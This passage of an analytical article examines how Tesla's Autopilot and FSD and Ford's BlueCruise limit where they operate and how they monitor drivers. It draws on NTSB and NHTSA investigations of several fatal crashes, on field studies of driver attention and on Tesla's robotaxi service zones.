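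Some limits remain in the software. The car requires a fastened seat belt, and a blocked camera can make FSD unavailable. On certain older cars, FSD will not run with the headlights off. A new release can also change the rules. In May 2026 Tesla told owners not to use FSD with a bike rack attached, and in November version 15 added a mode for using FSD with one.

At the end of the third quarter of 2026, Tesla had 1.74 million paying FSD customers, and about 75 percent of new Teslas in North America came with the system, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). FSD is on sale in around 20 markets. Even version 15 requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

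### Controls that leave the choice open

Tesla uses warnings, speed caps and penalties for inattention instead of a boundary. The warnings were once very slow. At the time of the Mountain View crash, Autopilot allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel on some highways. During the last 15 minutes of that trip, the driver's hands were off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds, and the car gave no alert.

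Tesla later shortened the intervals and varied them with speed. By early 2020, a driver at 25 mph got a visual warning after 60 seconds without detectable force on the wheel, and a driver at 90 mph got one after 10 seconds. Before the warning, the car travels about 2,200 feet at 25 mph and 1,320 feet at 90 mph. European rules already required a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that it had designed its European cars to comply, so it chose the longer intervals for its American cars.

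Speed caps reduce the harm from a poor choice of road while leaving that choice to the driver. The 2016 version of Autopilot already capped speed on undivided roads. In the US version of FSD, the driver now picks a speed profile. The profiles range from Sloth, the default, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max, the fastest. In Europe, Tesla used to let drivers set a margin of up to 50 percent above the detected limit. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum margin to 10 percent on newer cars and reset the margin to zero each time the driver starts the car.

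A cabin camera now does most of the driver monitoring. It can detect a handheld phone, and a warning appears on the display if the driver repeatedly looks away. When the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the car prompts the driver to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver ignores a series of escalating warnings, FSD disables itself for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. If the driver then fails to steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. A driver who accumulates enough strikeouts loses access to FSD for a week.

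These terms were stricter about the driver's hands in the April 2025 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, and they still are in the August 2026 edition for older Model S cars.

| | US, April 2025 | US, May 2026 | Older Model S, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel at all times | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main check on attention | Cabin camera | Cabin camera | Force on the wheel |
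| Strikeouts before a week's suspension | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Time until a strikeout lapses | 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |

A strikeout lapses only if the driver gets no other in the meantime. Under the 2026 terms, a driver who got one every four days would accumulate about 90 a year without being suspended. The penalty affects drivers who ignore warnings on trip after trip, but someone who does so once or twice a week can carry on.

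Version 15 loosened the monitoring further for some drivers. Tesla lists "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" among its improvements. In 2020, warnings came earlier at higher speeds. This change appears to do the opposite, although Tesla does not give the new intervals in the release notes.

### Is the driver attentive?

The NTSB found that driver disengagement was a critical factor in all four Tesla crashes it investigated between 2016 and 2019. Those cars measured drivers' attention only by force on the steering wheel. The car in the Mountain View crash detected no such force for 43 percent of the last minute before impact. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between Autopilot's abilities and its checks on drivers, Tech Times reports, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023.

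Cabin cameras address much of that criticism because they check where the driver is looking, but they can fail. Digital Trends describes a driver filmed in British Columbia in July 2026, apparently asleep behind large sunglasses at about 100 km/h, and reports that owners have fooled the camera with plastic dolls' heads. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. These cases show that drivers can evade the monitoring, deliberately or not, but the inequality depends on how often this happens, and a few dozen videos from a fleet with 1.74 million paying customers cannot establish that rate.

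Tesla's accounts of how the camera handles sunglasses also differ. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera does not monitor drivers whose sunglasses hide their eyes, while Tesla told US owners in May 2026 that monitoring stays active if they wear sunglasses. Tesla's release notes for version 15 list better availability with hats and sunglasses, so the earlier software probably worked with them only some of the time.

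Tesla itself warns, in the Dutch-market edition of its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that the system may fail to alert an inattentive driver, and that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to disengage. Yet its chief executive, Elon Musk, has encouraged the inattention that the monitoring is meant to prevent. Asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state. Tesla's safety case depends on attentive drivers, and telling them that they can sometimes look at their phones weakens it.

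### Does the driver know the limits?

A driver who decides where and when to use the system needs some idea of what it can handle. Tesla makes drivers responsible for learning this, and its long list of situations that may need intervention includes encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, unprotected turns across fast traffic, merges onto busy high-speed roads, debris, construction zones, and narrow roads with oncoming cars. Tesla adds that the list covers only a fraction of the possible scenarios and that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal". It also tells drivers never to predict whether FSD will stop at an intersection or continue through it.

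These warnings are candid, but they undermine the claim that drivers can choose suitable conditions. A driver can avoid construction zones but has no way to avoid unsuitable conditions that appear normal.

Tesla's defenders reasonably reply that the driver does not need to know the system's limits, because someone who watches every manoeuvre as if it might fail will catch the mistakes whether or not they could have predicted them. But anyone who argues this has given up the idea that drivers protect themselves by choosing the right roads. Safety then depends on constant attention and enough time to react.

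### Can the driver take over in time?

A driver who sees cones half a mile ahead can switch FSD off long before reaching them, and this sort of anticipation is the best evidence for Tesla's position. But NHTSA's defect investigators, whose work the NTSB cites, found that most crash events leave a driver less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. At Mountain View, Autopilot steered towards the barrier less than six seconds before the impact. Warnings that begin after ten seconds or more without hands on the wheel can improve a driver's habits, but they come too late for most emergencies.

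The type of road matters even when the driver is fully attentive. A car six and a half feet wide, centred in a 12-foot lane, has less than three feet to spare on each side. If it drifts left at three feet per second, about the pace of an ordinary lane change, it reaches the line in 0.9 seconds. A driver who takes a second and a half to respond won't do so until the car is more than a foot and a half over the line. On a divided highway, the car would then be in the next lane or on the shoulder, where there may be room to recover, but on an undivided road it would be facing oncoming traffic. A driver whose hands were already on the wheel might respond sooner, but Tesla no longer asks for this in the US version.

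Tesla's statement that attentive drivers can use the automation safely on undivided roads is too strong as a general rule. It holds for errors that develop slowly or that a driver can anticipate. For sudden errors, safety depends on how rarely the software makes them, which the driver cannot judge from behind the wheel.

The NTSB was harsher in 2020, writing that by relying on drivers to be attentive at all times and to know where to use the system, Tesla had created a system "designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse". The agency was writing about Autopilot, which had long warning intervals and detected crossing trucks poorly. FSD has improved on both, but the reasoning still applies, because a designer who can predict that some drivers will look away has to account for them when judging whether the design is safe.

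### Why Tesla's driverless taxis have a boundary

Tesla does limit where its cars can operate without a driver. It opened its robotaxi service to the public in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, covering roughly 20 square miles. By December 2026 the service covered 690 square miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Riders can book a driverless trip only if the whole route stays inside the boundary, as Teslarati's *Tesla expands driverless Robotaxi geofence in Austin* (2026) explains. Infobae's *Tesla cubre toda una ciudad con sus robotaxis que se manejan solos* (2026) reports that before widening the area, Tesla has to map the streets, train the software on local driving and validate how the car handles roadworks, pedestrian crossings and local weather. A car that reaches the edge stops or changes its route.

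Some of the taxis in Austin and Dallas are Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). A passenger in one could not take over the driving.

Tesla's enforcement of a boundary on its driverless taxis does not contradict what it told the NTSB about Level 2, since the taxis have no driver to judge the conditions. SAE International makes the same distinction. But the taxis show that Tesla can build and enforce a boundary, and that it chooses not to include one in FSD.

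The boundary of a robotaxi service area does not necessarily mark the limit of what the cars can handle. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, reports that Tesla drew its Houston service area in the shape of a rocket, with 34 cars to cover it. No plausible set of safety tests would produce that outline. The shape alone does not show whether Tesla drew it well inside a larger area that it had already checked or paid less attention to the limits than it should have.

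The routes inside the zones are more informative. Tesla's taxis mainly use slower roads and mostly avoid highways and the more complex parts of cities, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, though Musk says highway trips are coming soon. Ford and GM instead introduced hands-free driving on highways first. Both choices make sense. Highways suit automation with a driver watching because nothing crosses them. Speed matters more when there is no driver, because a car at 65 mph has about three and a half times the kinetic energy of one at 35, and a car stopped in a freeway lane is in far more danger than one stopped on a city street. The right ODD therefore depends on what the person in the car is expected to do, and Tesla's avoidance of highways does not prove that its software steers worse there.

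Tesla plans to keep the boundary when customers' cars begin driving without supervision. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI software, said in October 2026 that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi network from about the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its zones. Musk has since suggested that trials could start in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model*. He also told shareholders that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027, limited only by government approval. If he is right, the boundary is temporary, and the case for enforcing one on supervised cars will weaken too.

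For now, Tesla's driverless zones are the places where it is willing to accept $r_n$, the crash rate with nobody watching. They are only a rough guide to where FSD could manage alone, because the taxis may run different software from customers' cars. An owner in Austin can switch on FSD on a highway where Tesla does not yet send its driverless taxis. This is consistent with everything Tesla has said, as long as the driver is attentive. If the driver falls asleep, the car is driving unsupervised on a road where Tesla has not yet been willing to run a car without a driver.

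## Do drivers keep the system to the roads it was designed for?

Some drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for. The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which a Tesla was running Autopilot. Two happened on highways with cross traffic, outside the conditions in Tesla's manual, and two on freeways, which the manual recommended. None of the four drivers braked or steered before the impact. Limiting the automation to certain types of road addresses its use in the wrong place but not the drivers' failure to watch it.

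| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 | Culver City, 2018 | Mountain View, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with side roads | Divided highway with side roads | Freeway carpool lane | Freeway, beside a left exit |
| Speed at impact (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) | 31 mph (65) | 71 mph (65) |
| What the car hit | Crossing truck | Crossing truck | Parked fire truck | End of a concrete barrier |
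| Autopilot on without a break for | 6 minutes | 10 seconds | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Hands detected while Autopilot was on | 25 seconds of 37 minutes | About 2 seconds of 10 | 78 seconds of 29 minutes | About two-thirds of the time |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Two trucks crossing a highway

The Williston driver was traveling from a job in Cedar Key, Florida, to his next one on a clear, dry afternoon. On State Road 24, a two-lane road, he had the cruise control set to 70 mph for almost 29 minutes, although the car capped its speed there at 65. On US-27A he raised the setting to 74 mph, then did not touch the controls again in the 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash. The NTSB found no record that Autopilot had detected the truck turning across his path, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. The car gave no warning and did not brake, and the semitrailer sheared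 off its roof.

The car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, about 1 percent of his automated driving. At highway speed, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, and a touch restarted the timer, so he could meet the system's requirements while hardly ever holding the wheel.

NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash nearly three years later in Delray Beach, on the other side of the state. US 441 has a median there, but 34 side roads and private driveways join it within five miles, an average of one every 780 feet. Before dawn on March 1, 2019, a truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign without stopping and started across the highway. The Tesla's driver had set his cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and switched on the automated steering 2.4 seconds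 later. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force on the steering wheel. It gave no warning because at 69 mph the first one was not due for about 25 seconds, or 2,530 feet.

This driver took the same road to work every day. He had researched Teslas for several years before buying one, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. He must have known that vehicles crossed the highway, though nobody can say whether he knew how badly Autopilot handled them.

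As at Williston, the NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot. This time it also found that Tesla had contributed by failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA by failing to develop a way to check such limits.

### Two freeways

In January 2018, a driver in Culver City, California, was using Autopilot in the carpool lane of Interstate 405, in slow traffic behind a large SUV or pickup. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights on. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved right to go around the truck. Autopilot no longer had a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated from 21 mph towards the 80 mph the driver had set. It detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before the car hit the fire truck, too late for the warning to help.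 The fire truck was empty, and the driver reported no injuries.

The driver survived, so NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) gives an unusually full account of how he used the system. He had never read the manual. He was having coffee and a bagel during the drive, and a witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or some other device. He denied this, and his phone records show no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash.

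The Tesla driver who crashed on I-405 had thought about where to use Autopilot. He liked carpool lanes best because cars there do not usually change lanes, and Tesla also considered I-405 a suitable road. His choice was sensible, but he crashed after the vehicle ahead changed lanes. The NTSB cited his inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, a design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Since the road was suitable, that guidance was presumably about keeping his hands on the wheel and paying attention.

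The Mountain View driver was commuting on US-101, about 83 feet behind another car. An exit lane split off to his left, and a widening wedge of pavement between the two lanes led to a concrete barrier. Autopilot steered into the wedge 5.9 seconds before the car hit the barrier. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a car ahead and accelerated from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75. Another car had crushed the barrier's crash cushion eleven days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired it in time.

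The driver probably knew better than most where his system failed, but he still left it on at that interchange. Four days before his death, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost driven him into the median there again. Investigators found two earlier trips in the car's data, on February 27 and March 19, when Autopilot had steered left at what appeared to be the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. On March 23, the day he died, a game was open on his phone and he did not react.

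The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists Autopilot's steering error first, then the driver's distraction, probably by the game, and his overreliance on Autopilot. It names the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The car detected his hands on the wheel far more often than the cars in Williston and Culver City detected their drivers', which supports the agency's view that force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention.

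### What a limit on road type would have changed

If Tesla had confined Autopilot to limited-access roads, the two Florida drivers could not have used it where they crashed, but the two California drivers could still have used it as they did.

Only a rule that barred Autopilot from roads with cross traffic would have covered the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. If Tesla had barred it only from the undivided roads that its own software classed as non-preferred, the Williston driver would have had to steer for himself along State Road 24 and through the town of Bronson, where US-27A is undivided. But the divider begins about a mile further on, so he could have switched Autopilot on more than five miles before he reached the truck. US 441 at Delray Beach also has a median, so the rule would have allowed Autopilot there too.

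Keeping Autopilot off would not necessarily have prevented the collisions, either. In both, a truck driver pulled out when he should have waited, and these roads are dangerous for everyone. The ten miles of US-27A around the Williston junction had 84 crashes in five years, four of them fatal. At Delray Beach, security video shows that another car passed in front of the truck about four seconds before the impact, and the truck started across only after that. A car at 69 mph covers about 405 feet in four seconds, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 365 feet to stop. An attentive driver could therefore have avoided the truck, as the NTSB concluded, but only narrowly. The Williston driver had up to 10.4 seconds, and a person steering by hand has to look at the road for most of that time, so restricting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for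 would very probably have saved a life there.

Two crashes out of four might suggest that half of the danger comes from using the system on the wrong roads. The figures cannot support that, because the NTSB chose which crashes to investigate, and four is a tiny number. Even a complete list of crashes would not be enough without mileage. Let $c$ be the share of automated crashes that happen outside the stated domain, and $q$ the share of automated miles driven there. The crash rate outside the domain, divided by the rate inside it, is

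$$\frac{c/(1-c)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

If $c$ is one half, the ratio is 9 when drivers do 10 percent of their automated miles outside the domain and 1 when they do half of them there. The NTSB's reports give no value for $q$. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation on, and in 2020 it classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. A high ratio would also need careful interpretation, because people driving by hand also have more collisions on roads with crossings.

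More specific limits might have applied to the two freeway crashes. Before drivers could enable the automated steering, Tesla showed them an on-screen notice not to use it where lane markings were absent, faded or ambiguous. At Mountain View, the line between the driver's lane and the wedge was worn and faded, while the line on the far side was clearer. Tesla's engineers thought that Autopilot had probably lost track of its lane for a moment or picked up the stronger line. So the road was of a type included in the stated domain, but its markings arguably put it outside that domain. A car that enforced the condition on markings would have warned the driver or handed back control as the lines became unclear.

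Tesla moved in that direction three months later by adding an immediate alert for a driver whose hands are off the wheel when the car detects unusual lane lines, or when it finds no valid lane and has no car ahead to follow. The NTSB could not say whether the alert would have prevented the crash.

A map could also exclude individual places. Autopilot had made the same mistake at that interchange at least twice in a month, and the driver had corrected it each time. A manufacturer that collected the locations of such corrections could block the system at one interchange and still allow it on the rest of the freeway. The data that investigators examined contained no satellite positions, so they had to infer the locations from the driver's routine.

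In the Culver City collision, the relevant information was a live report of the crash that had brought the fire truck to the freeway. That crash had happened about 25 minutes earlier, long enough for a traffic service to have sent the report to the car. A car that suspended its automation near reported incidents might have avoided the collision, but this approach would depend on somebody reporting each incident promptly and with the correct location.

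Better driver monitoring would probably have helped more in California than any of these limits. The Mountain View driver's phone showed the game in use during his drive to work every weekday morning that week. A camera that recognises a handheld phone could have triggered a warning on the first morning, if he was holding it. At Culver City, a driver who looked up when the vehicle ahead moved aside could have stopped from 21 mph in about 65 feet, and more than 100 feet were available.

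Whether a driver-monitoring camera would have helped at Delray Beach depends on how quickly it reacts. Suppose the driver looked away when the car stopped detecting his hands, 7.7 seconds before the impact. A warning after five seconds, the interval Ford uses in BlueCruise, would have left him 2.7 seconds, enough to brake to about 50 mph but not to stop. A warning after two seconds would have reached him before the truck began to cross. Nobody knows where he was looking, so this example shows only how little time even a good camera has when a driver looks away just after switching the system on.

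### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In investigation EA22-002, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on at the time or shortly before. It closed the investigation in April 2024, after Tesla had filed a recall.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the evidence on the 956 Tesla crashes the agency reviewed was uneven. Investigators studied 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in depth, using data recorders, logs and video from the cars' cameras. The other 510, from the following year, came from reports that manufacturers must file with NHTSA about crashes involving driving automation. Investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts of these crashes and had video and logs for only some of them.

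They then set aside 489 crashes. In 165, another vehicle was at fault, in 131 the evidence was insufficient, and in 81 Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash. A further 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, and the other 37 are listed only as "other".

Leaving out crashes that were another driver's fault makes sense in a search for defects in Teslas, but it weakens the review as evidence about where drivers use the system. A limit on road type is largely meant to prevent collisions with crossing traffic, and in those collisions the other driver has often failed to yield, as both truck drivers did in Florida. So some of the most relevant crashes may be among the 165 that were left out.

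NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as in the wet. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering, and the car drifted out of its lane.

The 211 frontal crashes include all 13 fatal crashes among the 467, with 14 deaths, and they are the best evidence on attention. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to a driver who was watching:

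| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Investigators could also establish how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of those, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and the figure for steering was 78 percent. NHTSA adds that these drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged, so drivers could meet them without paying attention.

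These times come from a different set of crashes than the earlier finding, by the same agency's investigators, that most crash events leave a driver less than three seconds. That finding concerned crash events in general, while NHTSA describes the frontal group as collisions in which an attentive driver had adequate time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Selecting those crashes pushes the times upwards. The table establishes that many crashes happened with ample warning, which is enough to show that Autopilot's monitoring was failing, but it cannot show what share of all Autopilot crashes an attentive driver would have avoided.

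NHTSA published much less about road choice, and neither document breaks the 467 crashes down by type of road. The two crashes NHTSA picked as examples do suggest that drivers were still using Autopilot outside its stated domain in 2023. In July of that year, near Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and someone died. The Williston crash seven years earlier was of the same kind. In March, in North Carolina, another Model Y travelling at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus, and school buses don't drop children off on freeways. In both cases NHTSA thought that an attentive driver would have seen the danger in time to avoid the crash or at least reduce its severity.

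The crashes on slippery roads are the clearest sign that drivers exceeded the stated conditions. They make up 145 of the 467 crashes, nearly a third, and NHTSA describes this use of Autopilot as outside Tesla's recommendations. None of the 145 was fatal. A geofence would not have prevented them unless it excluded the road for some other reason. Paying attention would have helped drivers less than in the frontal crashes, because a car leaves its lane almost as soon as its tyres lose grip. A driver can prevent such a crash mainly by slowing down or switching the system off beforehand, and a car can do so by detecting the wet road.

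The 111 crashes that followed accidental switch-offs have little to do with where the drivers were. Turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled Autopilot's steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. NHTSA attributed these crashes to drivers' disengagement combined with Autopilot's design. A change to the steering software would address them on every type of road.

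The review therefore gives strong support for better monitoring, good support for limits on weather, and only indirect support for limits on road type. Limits on road type could still matter a great deal, since the most severe collisions include those with crossing trucks, but no one can count these collisions from NHTSA's published categories.

### What drivers do on ordinary trips

Crash files cover only the trips that went wrong, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have also filmed people on everyday trips. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh, Cicchino and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month. Half drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and half drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which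 left the steering to the driver. By the end of the month, the drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or letting go of the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

A sample of ten people in one model of car cannot give a precise estimate. The volunteers knew cameras were recording them and probably behaved better than usual, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. Their attention slipped as they gained experience, which the theory of overreliance predicts.

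In a later study by the same institute, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. The NTSB cited much the same rate in 2026. Most warnings ended within seconds because the driver responded. Over the month the drivers learned the system's timing, much as the Williston driver seems to have done. They got better at responding before the warnings escalated but kept triggering them.

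Both studies measured attention, not choice of road. They help explain why a driver on a suitable freeway may fail to notice a fire truck, but they give no estimate of $q$, the share of automated miles driven outside the stated domain. That share would be far better evidence of whether drivers keep to the right roads than any collection of crashes. Manufacturers are best placed to supply it, since their cars record when the automation is on and can usually identify the road.

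### When every road is inside the domain

Tesla allows FSD on any type of road in the US, so a failure at a US junction occurs inside the stated domain. The issue is then whether Tesla defined that domain too broadly.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after receiving 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws with FSD on. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had driven through red lights, and others had turned or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla then acted to correct the problem there.

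At Joppa, as at Mountain View, the software repeatedly made the same mistake at the same place. To cover the Joppa junction, a limit by road type would have to exclude every junction with traffic lights, which would remove most of what distinguishes FSD from Autopilot. Blocking that one junction until the software improves would barely inconvenience owners, but the manufacturer can do that only after someone has reported the fault. Until then, safety depends on the driver, who may have a second or two to realise that the car is not going to stop. The 58 reports from 2.9 million cars cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because many drivers who brake in time will never report the incident.

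Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether a given crash happened inside the domain. On September 30, 2026, a Tesla Model X left Golden Gate Parkway in Naples, Florida, struck a traffic-light pole at an intersection and rolled over, killing a passenger. Police have not established the cause. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that Autopilot or FSD had been on, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026), which draws on an Electrek report. But Tesla withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether the road met the system's operating conditions as confidential business information. If manufacturers keep secret whether the road met those conditions, nobody outside the company and the regulator can count how often crashes happen outside the stated domain.

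Just before midnight on October 13, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car. Highway patrol officers were dealing with an earlier fatal crash and had marked the closure with cones, flares and flashing lights. NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026) reports that the two officers in the patrol car were seriously injured and later released from the hospital. The Tesla's driver, aged 22, told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on.

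NDTV reports the use of FSD as a fact, but the claim comes from the driver. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on at the moment of impact, and that the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The driver had some reason to mention the software, since doing so shifts part of the blame away from him, but he also admitted that he was asleep, which counts against him. The car's logs could show whether FSD was on.

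If his account is right, the Fairfield case resembles Culver City more than Williston. The road-type limits of every system discussed so far, including Ford's and GM's, allow interstates, so a geofence based on the permanent map would have let him switch the automation on. To respond to the temporary closure, the car would have needed a live report of the incident or the ability to recognise cones and flares across its lane. Its cabin camera would also have had to detect, at night, that the driver's eyes were closed, early enough for the car to wake him or stop before it reached the officers.

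## Does limiting a system to mapped highways prevent crashes?

Drivers using a geofenced system have also hit stopped vehicles on interstates. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles eight days apart, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. Both cars were in BlueCruise's hands-free mode on highways that Ford had approved for it, and both had the newest maps available. The geofence kept hands-free driving off roads where trucks cross, like those at Williston and Delray Beach, but it could not prevent a collision with a car stopped in the lane ahead.

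The NTSB reported on the two crashes together in March 2026.

| | San Antonio, February 24 | Philadelphia, March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Interstate 10, centre lane | Interstate 95, left lane, in a work zone |
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact (limit) | 74.7 mph (70) | 72.4 mph (45) |
| What the car hit | Stationary Honda CR-V | Stationary Hyundai Elantra, which it pushed into a Toyota Prius |
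| Longest possible view of the hazard | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Last warning to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Braking or evasive steering | None, by driver or car | None, by driver or car |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

### San Antonio

The Mach-E's driver was heading home to Houston, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped in the centre lane, although its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

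The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver looking ahead could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away. At 74.7 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 415 feet to stop. A woman driving ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid the same stationary car.

The Ford's camera recorded where its driver was looking in the last five seconds. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

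The car's software also classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more restarted BlueCruise's five-second timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 percent of the time looking elsewhere without ever getting a warning. Such brief glances are a poor way to notice something unexpected. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people who watched short clips of traffic missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time when only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard.

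The driver had already received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each after looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The first long glance must have begun about 34 seconds before the crash, so the total covers a slightly longer period, but it is still a long time to look away at 75 mph.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, expects more of a driver monitoring system before it gives a top rating. The car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or for ten seconds in total within any 30. The count restarts only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds, and the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road were all much shorter than that.

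The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also found that the crash was partly due to the Ford system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and to the Honda's position in the lane.

### Philadelphia

The Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of the Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. One of the two men was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car when the Mach-E reached them at 72.4 mph, killing both.

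The Mach-E's 23-year-old driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been going no faster than 64 mph. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash from a hospital test taken about three and a half hours afterwards. The estimate was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment.

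According to the monitoring system, she watched the road for all of the last five seconds, but the only picture the camera saved, two seconds before impact, suggests she didn't. It shows her facing forward with her forearms on the steering wheel and a dark, rectangular object in her left hand, probably a phone held at the top of the wheel.

Investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site. They had a man sit in the same position and look at a phone held upright, then sideways. Both times the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sat on the steering column and faced the driver, so it could not detect anything between the top of the wheel and the glass. The NTSB never obtained the driver's phone, and phone records show no call or text when the car crashed, so what she was doing with the phone is unknown.

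The car's speed reduced the time she had to respond. The curve and crest of the road allowed a view of at least 524 feet. Stopping from 72.4 mph takes about 395 feet, including a second and a half to react, which would have left her little more than a second to start responding. Stopping from 45 mph takes about 190 feet, which would have left five seconds. She may have had less time in either case, because another car swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before she reached them and could have hidden them from her, though the NTSB could not tell for how long.

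A collision at the higher speed is also far more violent. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so compared with a car obeying the limit, the Mach-E carried

$$\left(\frac{72.4}{45}\right)^2 \approx 2.6$$

times as much.

The NTSB listed the driver's impairment first in its statement of probable cause, along with her distraction, likely by the phone, and her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It added that she was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and that Ford contributed to the crash by failing to properly integrate the car's speed-limiting function with its automation.

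Drunk drivers also crash while steering by hand, so this case cannot show that BlueCruise made her more dangerous. It does show how little a geofence can do about the person behind the wheel. Both Mach-Es' systems correctly placed the car inside its ODD but wrongly treated the driver as ready.

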